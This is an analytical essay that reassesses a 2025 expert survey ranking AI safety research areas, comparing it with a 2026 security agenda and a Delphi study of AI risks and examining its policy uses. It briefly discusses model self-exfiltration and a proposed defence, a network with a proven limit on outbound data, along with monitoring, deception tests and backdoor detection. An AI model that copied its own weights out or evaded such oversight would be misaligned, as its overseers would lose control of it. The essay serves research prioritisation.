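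Access control is harder than it looks because AI developers need new kinds of control and have to fit them into systems their staff use every day. Companies already restrict who can open sensitive files, and one standard safeguard is to require several people to approve an action. But AI agents now do more of the work, and Gekker and colleagues expect human reviewers to get tired and approve requests without checking them properly. Having other agents review the requests provides less protection, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

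Self-exfiltration is difficult to prevent because the developer is trying to contain software that may be trying to escape. One approach is to build a network with a mathematically proven limit on how much data an agent can send out. The model's weights are very large, so a low enough limit would make copying them impractically slow.

In the past, few engineers could use the tools for such proofs, which took an enormous amount of labour. Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents could greatly reduce that labour. If they are right, the tractability score of 2.75, from early 2025, may already be too low.

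Eliciting latent knowledge has a different problem. Researchers can easily check a method when they already know what knowledge the model contains, but they most need the method when they don't. More money would pay for more experiments but might not produce the idea needed to solve this problem.

The tractability ratings also depend on who gave them. Four people in the cybersecurity category gave the detection of poisoned data and modified models a mean of 3.00. Defences against poisoning and backdoors, a very similar area in the robustness category, had a mean of 3.75 from four ratings. The two sets of ratings differ by only three points in total, but that is enough to put the first area on the "hard" list and keep the second off it.

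Small grants could still help with parts of these problems. For confidential computing, Gekker and colleagues suggest a common way to verify that a protected processor is genuine, tests of how much the protection slows a model down, and shared tools for managing encryption keys. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* describes its problems as important but not necessarily easy, and says there is great value in breaking them down and studying what is feasible, which is where a funder with $10 million could reasonably start.

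### How the 2026 agenda set its priorities

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues is a partial check on these results. Gekker and colleagues work at Irregular, an AI security company, the research organisation RAND, and five other organisations. They invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five, who helped shape the first list of projects. The 14 workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, expanded the list to 68 projects.

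Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers replaced these scores with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, which the authors say better reflects the wording of their scoring guide. They then calculated cost-effectiveness with this formula:

cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part divides the credit equally. If four teams are already working on a project, a fifth gets one-fifth of the benefit.

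The scale can show large differences in importance, which the 2025 survey's scale can't, but it also lets one participant's score change a project's mean a lot. The national deterrence strategy, which ranked first for importance, had a mean score of 46.89. The published mean and standard deviation fit only one set of scores: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. So only nine of the 14 participants scored the top project, and if one of them had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its mean would have risen by ten points, while the means of the whole top ten span less than 12 points.

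Confidential computing came fourth with 42.73, which implies four ratings of 5 and seven of 4. An ordinary average of the original scores would give it 4.36 and the deterrence strategy only 4.00, so funders shouldn't give much weight to the order of the top ten.

The other projects in the top five were sharing government intelligence about threats with AI companies (46.75), rules for what AI agents may do (46.00), and using AI to write more secure code (41.00). The projects that scored highest for cost-effectiveness were an online hub of security resources (2.29), methods for auditing AI companies (1.74), and specifications for high-level red-teaming (1.27). Irregular sells auditing and red-teaming, and its staff helped design the study. The authors disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

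Nine of the top ten priorities have a cost-effectiveness below 0.2, which fits the agenda's finding that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Irregular adds that no single actor can take them all on. But a low cost-effectiveness can also mean that many teams are already working on a project, and the authors don't publish the effort scores or the counts of existing work, though they say the counts had the least influence on the overall priorities.

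Confidential computing probably scored low partly because Microsoft and OpenAI are already working together on it, as are Amazon and Anthropic.

### How far the two methods agree

Several of the 2025 survey's areas have a rough counterpart in the 2026 agenda:

| 2025 research area | Importance | Tractability | Closest 2026 project | 2026 importance | 2026 cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
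| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Weight security | 4.50 | 3.25 | Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | Rules for what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | Provable limits on what AI can do | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Quantifying cyber threats | 4.25 | 4.25 | Studying how AI could attack its own host systems | 29.13 | 0.65 |

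Gekker and colleagues publish scores for 20 projects, and the four with the lowest cost-effectiveness match four of the areas the survey's experts judged important but hard. Both groups of experts also thought that studying cyber threats was more feasible than building strong defences.

The comparison is limited because the pairs don't match exactly. For example, access control in the survey is mainly about protecting weights, while the 2026 project is about what agents are allowed to do in the outside world. Supply-chain integrity, which had the second-largest gap in the survey, isn't one of the 18 priorities in the 2026 agenda.

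The two studies also aren't fully independent. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote the 2026 agenda and gave feedback on the 2025 survey. Sella Nevo, a senior author of the agenda, was the lead author of work that the survey cites as an example of weight security research, so he was probably invited to take the survey.

The studies differ most on the importance of stopping people from copying a model through its answers. Someone can do this by sending the model many queries and training a new model to imitate the responses, without access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues say developers must solve this problem before a secure hardware module can deliver its full benefit. In the 2025 survey, four people gave this area a neutral 3.00 for importance, and it ranked 73rd. A funder who pays for weight security because of its high importance rating should probably consider this area too, despite its low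 rank.

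## How far can the ranking be trusted?

Of the 76 ranked areas, 34 have four or fewer ratings on at least one of the two statements, including six of the top ten. If one more respondent had answered "neutral" (3) to both statements about the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, its mean importance would have fallen from 5.00 to 4.50 and its mean tractability from 4.25 to 4.00. Its promise score would then have dropped from 21.25 to 18.00, the same score as the 10th-ranked area, managing conflicts between values.

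The same respondent would have much less effect on the score of an area with many ratings. Research on hidden capabilities has 16 ratings on each statement, and two more 3s would lower its score only from 18.59 to 17.93. But that would still move it from 6th place to 10th, because the scores around it are close together.

A fairer test is to add this neutral respondent to every area at once. Agent oversight would then lead with 18.45, followed by forecasting new abilities (18.00) and hidden capabilities (17.93). Eight of the published top ten would remain, but evaluation methodology and safety in multi-agent interactions would replace quantifying cyber threats and managing value conflicts. The ranking is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which areas did well, but not to their order.

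Small numbers of ratings also help explain which areas ranked highest and lowest. Four of the top five areas and four of the bottom five have four or fewer ratings on at least one statement, although such areas make up less than half of the list. Three people are much more likely than sixteen to all be enthusiastic or all be doubtful. With more respondents, most of these extreme scores would probably move towards the middle.

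### How large is the sampling error?

Sampling error is the part of a result that comes from having heard from these particular people and not from other, similar ones. Its typical size is the standard error. For a product of two means, a common approximation is:

SE² ≈ T² × (variance of importance ÷ number of importance ratings) + I² × (variance of tractability ÷ number of tractability ratings)

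Here SE is the standard error of the promise score, I is the mean importance and T the mean tractability. The formula assumes that the errors in the two means are independent. For hidden capabilities, the variances are 0.38 and 0.20, so:

4.25² × (0.38 ÷ 16) + 4.38² × (0.20 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.67

The square root is about 0.8. Two standard errors either side gives a range from about 17 to 20. A range calculated this way would contain the true value in roughly 95% of surveys.

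O'Brien and colleagues published variances for 15 areas. The table shows the same calculation for five of them. "Verifiable architectures" is research on designing AI systems that people can prove are safe.

| Research area | Promise score | Standard error | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent oversight | 19.70 | 1.4 | 16.8 to 22.6 |
| Hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 0.8 | 17.0 to 20.2 |
| Evaluation methodology | 17.40 | 1.0 | 15.3 to 19.5 |
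| Verifiable architectures | 13.06 | 2.5 | 8.1 to 18.0 |
| Causal incentives | 8.41 | 1.8 | 4.9 to 12.0 |

Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, more than rated most areas, but they disagreed so much that it could rank anywhere from about 10th to about 71st if the other areas' scores stayed the same.

Agent oversight leads hidden capabilities by 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. The ten-point gap between hidden capabilities and causal incentives is about five times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Funders can take large gaps between well-covered areas seriously, but not small ones.

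These ranges are probably too narrow. Someone enthusiastic about an area is likely to rate it highly on both statements, so the errors in the two means may shift the score in the same direction. In the worst case, the standard error would be about 1.1 for hidden capabilities and 3.5 for verifiable architectures. The formula also assumes a random sample of all specialists, but the authors invited people mainly through their papers, and only about a tenth answered.

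The method fails for the top-ranked area. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5, so the variance is zero and the formula gives the mean of 5.00 no uncertainty. But if only 60% of specialists would give the area a 5, three people picked at random would all do so about 22% of the time.

### The order among well-covered areas

One way to reduce the problem is to look only at the 21 areas with at least eight ratings on both statements.

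| Overall rank | Research area | Promise score | Ratings (importance, tractability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 9, 9 |
| 6 | Finding and dealing with hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 16, 16 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 14, 15 |
| 20 | Safety of giving tools to LLM agents | 15.99 | 9, 9 |
| 22 | Studying misalignment in simplified models | 15.70 | 14, 14 |
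| 24 | Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 15.50 | 15, 16 |
| 25 | Improving evaluation robustness | 15.45 | 15, 15 |
| 29 | Transparency | 14.95 | 8, 8 |
| 32 | Debate between models | 14.35 | 10, 10 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 13.81 | 8, 8 |
| 43 | Better ways to learn people's preferences | 13.20 | 10, 9 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 13.06 | 12, 12 |
| 46 | Lifelong learning and goals in LLM agents | 13.04 | 9, 9 |
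| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 12.89 | 9, 9 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 11.84 | 10, 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 11.80 | 11, 11 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 10.96 | 11, 11 |
| 63 | Recursive reward modelling | 10.07 | 9, 8 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 8.68 | 10, 10 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | 8.41 | 10, 10 |
| 72 | Control theory applications | 8.04 | 11, 10 |

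Agent oversight, hidden capabilities and evaluation methodology lead this list. All five areas in the science of evaluation are in its top seven, and all six areas in theoretical foundations and provable safety are in its bottom ten. The preference for evaluation over this kind of theory therefore doesn't depend on the areas that only three or four people rated.

The shorter list can't replace the full ranking, though, because its 21 areas come from only five of the 20 categories. None of them is about computer security, hardware, groups of agents or tests for specific dangers such as biological weapons, so a funder can't use the list to choose between data-centre security and agent oversight.

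### Different people rated different areas

A larger sample would reduce sampling error, but comparing areas from different categories would still be fair only if the groups who rated those areas were equally strict.

Small differences in how strictly raters score can change an area's rank substantially. Cyber evaluations ranked 5th with means of 4.50 and 4.25. If its four raters had held the same opinions but marked half a point lower on both statements, its score would have been 15.00 instead of 19.13, the same as the area in 28th place.

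The same goes for the other tests of dangerous abilities. Three of the top five areas are domain-specific evaluations, a category rated by the same three or four people. If they scored these areas half a point too high, correcting the error would lower all three to scores that now rank between about 20th and 28th. As with the multi-agent areas, several high rankings from one small group are little more evidence than a single high ranking.

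Respondents may also have overrated their own fields, out of loyalty or because they had chosen work they already believed in. O'Brien and colleagues say they asked people to stay within their expertise partly to make any such bias more uniform. If everyone overrates their own field by the same amount, every score is too high but the ranking stays the same.

That defence works only if the bias is about equal across fields, which seems unlikely. People who design tests for biological weapons usually chose the subject because their work could prevent mass deaths, which is what the importance statement is about. People who study why neural networks generalise often have other reasons, and the three respondents who rated double descent gave it a mean of 2.00 for importance. But that low score also suggests that respondents didn't simply promote their own fields, although those three may have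 worked on something else and chosen the category because they knew enough about it to be sceptical.

The authors say they couldn't check for own-field bias because the survey was anonymous. This is only partly convincing, because an anonymous questionnaire can still ask for someone's research field. This one offered only broad options such as "Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence". The authors seem to recognise this, because one remedy they propose is asking respondents for their areas of expertise and using the answers in the analysis.

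They also propose broader sampling, clearer questions about experience and roles, and workshops or follow-up studies on the reasons behind the ratings. They want to involve other affected groups and the public, since technical expertise doesn't settle which values research should serve. For now, they call the results "directional" and advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

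Broader sampling would require many more respondents. Giving all 105 areas the 16 ratings that hidden capabilities received would take 1,680 assessments, about three times as many as the survey collected. At ten assessments per person, that means roughly 160 respondents and, at the survey's response rate, nearly 1,600 invitations. Even that would be enough only if respondents spread themselves evenly across the categories.

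An easier improvement would be to have every respondent rate the same three or four widely known areas as well as their own. The authors could then see which groups tend to give high marks and adjust for it. Some people would be judging work they don't know well, so the estimate of each group's strictness would be rough, but it would still be better than having none.

### Where respondents agreed and disagreed

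O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by averaging each area's variance on importance and its variance on tractability. These five areas had the least spread in their ratings:

| Research area | Importance variance | Tractability variance | Combined | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 6 |
| Multi-agent security | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Validating interpretability methods | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 13 |
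| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 4 |

These ten had the most:

| Research area | Importance variance | Tractability variance | Combined | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 2.63 | 2.97 | 2.80 | 45 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 | 2.17 | 2.56 | 60 |
| Data-centre security | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.21 | 34 |
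| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 1.30 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 62 |
| Tamper-proofing | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 48 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 49 |
| Interpretability foundations | 2.55 | 1.29 | 1.92 | 55 |
| Causal incentives | 1.43 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 71 |
| Robustness to vague instructions | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.82 | 26 |
| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 2.29 | 1.33 | 1.81 | 61 |

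The authors observe that the areas with the most agreement tend to rank highly. This is partly because the scale stops at 5. An area with a mean of 4.4 can't have many low ratings, and its largest possible variance is only about half that of an area with a mean near 3. But the variances in the top table are far below even that smaller maximum, so the scale alone doesn't explain the agreement.

All 15 areas have at least five ratings on each statement. Since 34 of the 76 ranked areas have fewer, the authors probably left those out of the comparison, though they don't say so. The tables therefore don't show how far respondents agreed on the weapons, deception and cyber tests.

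Respondents were sharply divided on verifiable architectures, which the mean ratings don't show. Only one set of tractability ratings fits the published figures: five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring measurable advances, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. The mean of 3.33 is close to neutral, but eight of the twelve people chose an extreme. Two sets of importance ratings fit the figures, and neither includes a neutral answer.

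Again, nobody was neutral on the importance of feature and circuit analysis, in which researchers try to identify the concepts a model represents internally and the connections that process them. Either five people agreed that it was important and two strongly disagreed, or four agreed and three disagreed.

A funder should read a split like this differently from a set of neutral ratings. If the enthusiasts know something the sceptics don't, an area in 45th place could be an excellent use of money. The ratings can't show who is right, and the paper doesn't report either side's arguments, so a funder would have to ask for them.

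Four of the ten most disputed areas are in the hardware and infrastructure security category, although the authors count three. The authors suggest that experts fundamentally disagree about how to make progress in this field. That may be too strong, because seven people chose the category and probably rated all four areas, so one or two sceptics could have put several of them on the list. For example, the ratings for the importance of data-centre security fit either one person who strongly disagreed while six agreed, or two who disagreed while five strongly agreed.

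### Did 52 of the 53 respondents really send a strong signal?

The authors' most optimistic finding is that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both statements. They call this "a strong signal" for funders, but the average respondent rated about ten areas and had to rate only one of them that highly to be counted among the 52.

Suppose that a respondent has a 40% chance of giving any particular area at least 4 on both statements. The chance that the respondent rates none of ten areas that highly is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so on average 52.7 of the 53 respondents would find at least one promising area. The 40% is only an illustration, but the result changes little with a 30% chance, which gives 51.5 respondents.

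This calculation is too simple in two ways. Some people rated far fewer than ten areas, and someone who rated only five would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Also, a pessimist who rejects one area is more likely to reject the next. Both effects would lower the expected number, so 52 is slightly more informative than it first appears. It suggests that hardly any respondents thought their whole field was hopeless.

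That is still not very surprising among people who mostly chose to work on these problems and then took the time to answer a questionnaire about funding them. The 52 people also don't necessarily agree with each other, since each could have had a different area in mind. The share of the 546 assessments with ratings of at least 4 on both statements would be more useful, but the authors didn't publish it.

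### Letting experts revise their answers

O'Brien and colleagues collected each respondent's ratings once and didn't show them anyone else's. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland (GlobeNewswire, 2026), used this method to study 24 AI risks.

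The 272 experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the whole group had answered and why, and could revise their ratings. 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, more than twice as many as rated any area in the IAPS survey.

Feedback is especially useful when a question is ambiguous. Two people who had different research in mind when they rated "evaluation methodology" could discover this from each other's comments. Comments might also resolve some of the disagreement about verifiable architectures and would give reasons for the rest. People might also drift towards the majority without being persuaded, though anonymity reduces the pressure to conform.

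Saeri and colleagues also set a demanding standard for consensus in the parts of their study that used a five-point scale. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median (the middle answer), and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Of the five areas with the most agreement in the 2025 survey, three would meet this standard on tractability (hidden capabilities, multi-agent security and validating interpretability methods), but none would meet it on both statements. Small groups can easily fail this test, because one answer out of nine that is more than a point from the median is enough. The 2025 respondents also had no chance to converge. Even so, these results are a reason to be careful with the word "consensus".

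More experts and more rounds didn't produce a clear order at the top of the ranking in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The five worst risks had mean severity scores of 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the paper's headings names only the first three, although the fourth, the concentration of power, scored just 0.02 points lower.

The Delphi study also shares the problem of own-field bias. Experts rated the severity of risks only in domains where they had relevant knowledge, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have been especially worried about those domains. But everyone also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Relying too much on AI came 8th on that question but 20th on severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may see risks outside their own expertise differently, or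 that the severity scale missed something they cared about. A similar question in the 2025 survey would have shown whether people who don't work on dangerous-capability tests value them as highly as the few who rated them.

The high importance ratings from those few have some indirect support, because a much larger group seems to share the worry behind them. 120 experts rated the severity of "dangerous capabilities", and its mean was among the three highest of all the risks. This risk includes deception, persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons development and situational awareness, which are almost the same subjects as the tests that ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th in the 2025 survey.

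Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, so their study offers no such support for tractability. Their experts did estimate that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years from about 22% to 12%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. But Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the reduction is large because the risk is easier to reduce or because it started higher. The measures could also include regulation, which the 2025 survey left out.

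## What did the authors recommend, and who has used the results?

O'Brien and colleagues give funders and policymakers fairly specific advice about sums and periods. The ratings support some of it better than the rest.

| Horizon | Advice | What the ratings support | What the authors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two years, under $10 million | Independent dangerous-capability evaluations, "scalable oversight tools" and multi-agent testbeds | Most of this work has high promise scores | Outsiders should do the evaluations, and the work has too little money |
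| Two to five years, over $10 million | Coordinated programmes on AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security | Several of these areas are important but hard to advance with $10 million | More money and time would solve the problem |
| No set period | Talent programmes, cheaper access to advanced models, and government lists of research gaps | No rating question covered these | All of it, with some help from written comments |

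### The advice for the first two years

The short-term advice follows the ranking fairly closely, but its budget doesn't match the one in the survey question. Respondents judged what about $10 million would do for a single area. The advice covers ten areas (three ranked tests for specific dangers, the oversight of LLM agents, and six areas on groups of agents), so funding them all at that level would take about $100 million. A funder with less than $10 million has to choose one area or spread the money thinly, and respondents didn't rate what a smaller grant would achieve.

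The phrase "scalable oversight tools" is confusing because the survey has a category called "scalable oversight and alignment techniques", whose five areas ranked only 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The authors probably meant the oversight work that ranked well, monitoring LLM agents, which is in a different category. A funder who looked up the phrase in the survey's list would instead find reinforcement learning from AI feedback and debate between models.

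Respondents also didn't rate who should do the research. The authors argue for independent evaluators because developers may gain from understating what a model can do, and so may invest too little in finding its hidden abilities. The argument about incentives is sensible, although the authors acknowledge that companies, including Anthropic, have done some of this work.

The authors describe the short-term priorities as "undercapitalized relative to risk". This is their inference, since no rating question covered current funding and the written comments provide little evidence about it. Underfunding is also hard to judge from total spending. The paper reports that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The total is large, but an even split would give each area less than $2 million, so a single area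 could still be short of funds.

They also claim "strong expert consensus" for this advice, but only three people rated the importance of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those ratings agreed closely and must have been two 5s and a 4, because no other three ratings give the published mean.

### Larger programmes and government action

The advice for two to five years assumes that the hard areas are expensive and slow, and that enough money would produce progress in them. This is a guess, because respondents did not rate what a larger budget could achieve. It is a good guess for confidential computing, where engineers can name the parts they still have to build, but a weaker one for areas where researchers lack a promising idea.

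The advice for that period also mentions only security, although the authors write in their summary that work on understanding models probably needs large, multi-year programmes too. A funder with $50 million who read only the advice would miss research on how LLMs reason, which received the top importance rating.

The authors want the US government to pay for much of this work. They suggest that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, directly support the most promising areas. They note that $10 million is a modest grant by government standards, and that governments can also afford the larger sums that supply-chain security and access control may need.

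Their other proposals depend on why an area gets too little research:

- If funders don't know about a gap, officials can publicise it or list it as a government priority.
- If too few people have the skills, the government can pay for scholarships, make it easier for leading foreign researchers to work in the United States, and encourage the use of AI models to speed up the research.
- If researchers can't get access to advanced models, companies can waive their fees or let outsiders study a model before release, perhaps in return for tax incentives.

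This is a useful way to think about the problem, but the published results rarely show which cause applies to which area. The authors may have much of the missing information in respondents' written answers about obstacles. A summary of those answers would probably help a policymaker more than the exact ranks do.

### The Federation of American Scientists memo

The clearest documented use of the survey is a memo by one of its authors, Jam Kraprayoon. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, published the memo on 10 June 2025, two weeks after IAPS published the survey report. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) urged the US government to fund research on three problems: unexpected abilities and behaviour in AI systems, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, and the risks of a world with many AI agents.

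Much of the wording comes from the survey. The two sentences on hardware security are identical to those in the questionnaire, and the paragraph on agents joins two of the survey's category descriptions with small changes. The example papers seem to come from the survey's list too. One is the survey's example paper for automated AI R&D evaluations, an area that received too few ratings to be ranked.

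Kraprayoon also writes that recent research has found "substantial expert consensus" around priority areas for these three problems. The sentence doesn't name the research, but the shared wording, the date and the author make the survey the obvious candidate. Averaging the promise scores of the ranked areas in each category gives a rough test of the claim:

| Problem in the memo | Matching survey categories | Average promise score |
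|---|---|---|
| Unexpected abilities and behaviour | Domain-specific evaluations | 19.85 |
| | Science of AI evaluation | 16.53 |
| | In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 15.77 |
| Many AI agents | Multi-agent interactions | 17.45 |
| | Agentic LLMs and single-agent risks | 16.00 |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Hardware and infrastructure security | 13.41 |

Two of the three problems match the survey well, since they cover its five categories with the highest averages. The evidence is still uneven, because only three of the seven areas on learning, reasoning and scaling were ranked, and one of those came 70th.

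Hardware security's average is in the middle of the 15 categories that have ranked areas. It is about the same as the averages for robustness (13.41) and interpretability (13.53), and clearly below the average for choosing and operationalising values (15.76). Kraprayoon made hardware security a priority but none of those other three, so the ratings alone can't explain the choice.

"Consensus" is also the wrong word for hardware, which accounts for four of the ten areas with the most disagreement. Perhaps Kraprayoon meant that experts agree the problem matters, even if they disagree about what to do. That reading fits confidential computing and supply-chain integrity, which both have high importance ratings, but not the four disputed areas, where respondents also disagreed about importance.

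The memo's better argument for hardware security doesn't depend on the survey. Protecting AI systems from foreign governments will probably take years of research, and companies may fail to coordinate on it unless someone signals clear demand.

### What the memo asked for

Kraprayoon wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the NSF to name AI assurance and security as priorities in two documents due at the time, the AI Action Plan and a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan. Kraprayoon also wanted the two agencies to publish a yearly survey of progress and the most urgent problems.

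The second request was for a research consortium led by the NSF and DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. Kraprayoon proposed that the government pay for staff and set the direction, companies provide model access, computing credits and engineers, and universities provide researchers and facilities. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results.

Agencies would choose how to fund each project based on how developed the technology was. Small, fast grants would pay for basic research. Where engineers could define a clear goal, such as a secure computing cluster for training large models, the government could promise in advance to buy a product that met it. The survey's authors say that hard security problems need more money, and this plan adds a way to spend it.

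The third request was a fellowship for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and people who would manage the fast grants. The fellowship and grants together would cost about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon thought agencies could start with a pilot of $5–10 million and move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance.

### Did any of it happen?

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, matches part of the first request. It called for a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan. According to the American Institute of Physics, the research priorities it suggested for that plan included fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness.

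Those are neither the memo's three problems nor the survey's leading categories. Other parts of the Action Plan, including its support for evaluations and high-security data centres, are closer to the memo. In comments published by IAPS, Joe O'Brien, who co-led the survey, welcomed the research priorities but wanted the government to add others, such as interactions between agents, especially where industry neglects them. The survey supports adding interactions between agents, but not his point about neglect.

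It is hard to credit the survey with any of this, because IAPS didn't publish it until May 2025. IAPS had already asked the government in March to put a list of critical AI security technologies in the next strategic plan (IAPS, 2025), so the survey didn't prompt that request, though it gave IAPS more to put on the list. In April, the government's call for comments mentioned AI security, reliability and agents as possible research topics (Federal Register, 2025).

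By August 2026 the government had acted on much of the Action Plan, but mostly on paper. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as completed, 54 as partly implemented, and nine as in progress. The reviewers couldn't verify the other 33 from public sources. Their discussion doesn't mention the strategic plan, the fellowship, or a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF, so it is unclear what became of Kraprayoon's main requests.

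Some of the progress resembles the survey's advice, but that isn't evidence that the survey had any influence. O'Brien and colleagues recommended continued support for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. The resource has now supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center, but it existed before the survey. Many other people were also calling for more evaluations of advanced models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published several, though the public record doesn't show how agencies use the findings.

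### Other uses of the survey

IAPS also used the survey in the consultation on the strategic plan itself. In IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, the survey is one of the reasons the institute gives for being well placed to recommend goals. It proposed four:

- better security, reliability and capability assessments for AI models
- secure supply chains and infrastructure
- ways to monitor what adversaries' AI systems can do
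- evaluating, securing and supporting systems of many agents

Three of these have clear counterparts in the survey. Monitoring adversaries is not among the 105 areas, so that goal must have come from IAPS's other work. The consultation closed on 29 May 2025, two days after the survey came out. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* lists 333 responses, so officials had many other suggestions to consider.

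In these cases, an institute used its own research, so they don't show that outsiders found the ranking helpful. O'Brien and colleagues also brought the work to a research audience at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, according to its listing, but that doesn't show that anyone changed their plans because of it.

Overlap with other people's priorities is even weaker evidence that anyone used the results. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals covered some of the survey's top subjects, but it closed in April 2025, before the results were public. The later agenda from Irregular and RAND shares several priorities with the survey, as one would expect from specialists considering the same problems.

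### How summaries stretched the findings

An outside page, the EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, cites the survey to argue that a lack of research directions isn't what holds AI safety research back. It correctly reports that 52 of 53 "specialist respondents", or 98%, found at least one promising direction. The word "respondents" matters because about nine in ten of the specialists invited didn't answer, so the result may not hold for specialists in general. The figure is also weak support for the argument, because each respondent needed to like only one area to be counted.

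In their own summaries, the authors go further than the ratings can support. In the web version, O'Brien and colleagues say the high ranks of the multi-agent areas suggest that groups of agents present new risks, distinct from those of single agents. But a respondent could rate the work highly because familiar risks become worse when many agents interact, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether the risks were new.

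They also describe the list there as a ranking of "potential impact". Access control was rated one of the most important areas but ranked 44th because of its low tractability, so someone who read only that summary might mistakenly expect to find it near the top.

### Plans for a live version

Surveys like this go out of date quickly, so O'Brien and colleagues hope to run a continuously updated version. They planned to study whether this was feasible and invited interested readers to contact them. Kraprayoon's proposed yearly survey by OSTP and the NSF would also provide regular updates, with the advantage that the agencies setting the priorities would collect the evidence themselves.

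A live version would need many more respondents or a stable panel. If four people rate an area and someone who answered 3 is replaced by someone who answers 5, the mean rises by half a point even though nobody has changed their mind. With groups this small, a continuously updated ranking would mostly reflect who had answered recently.
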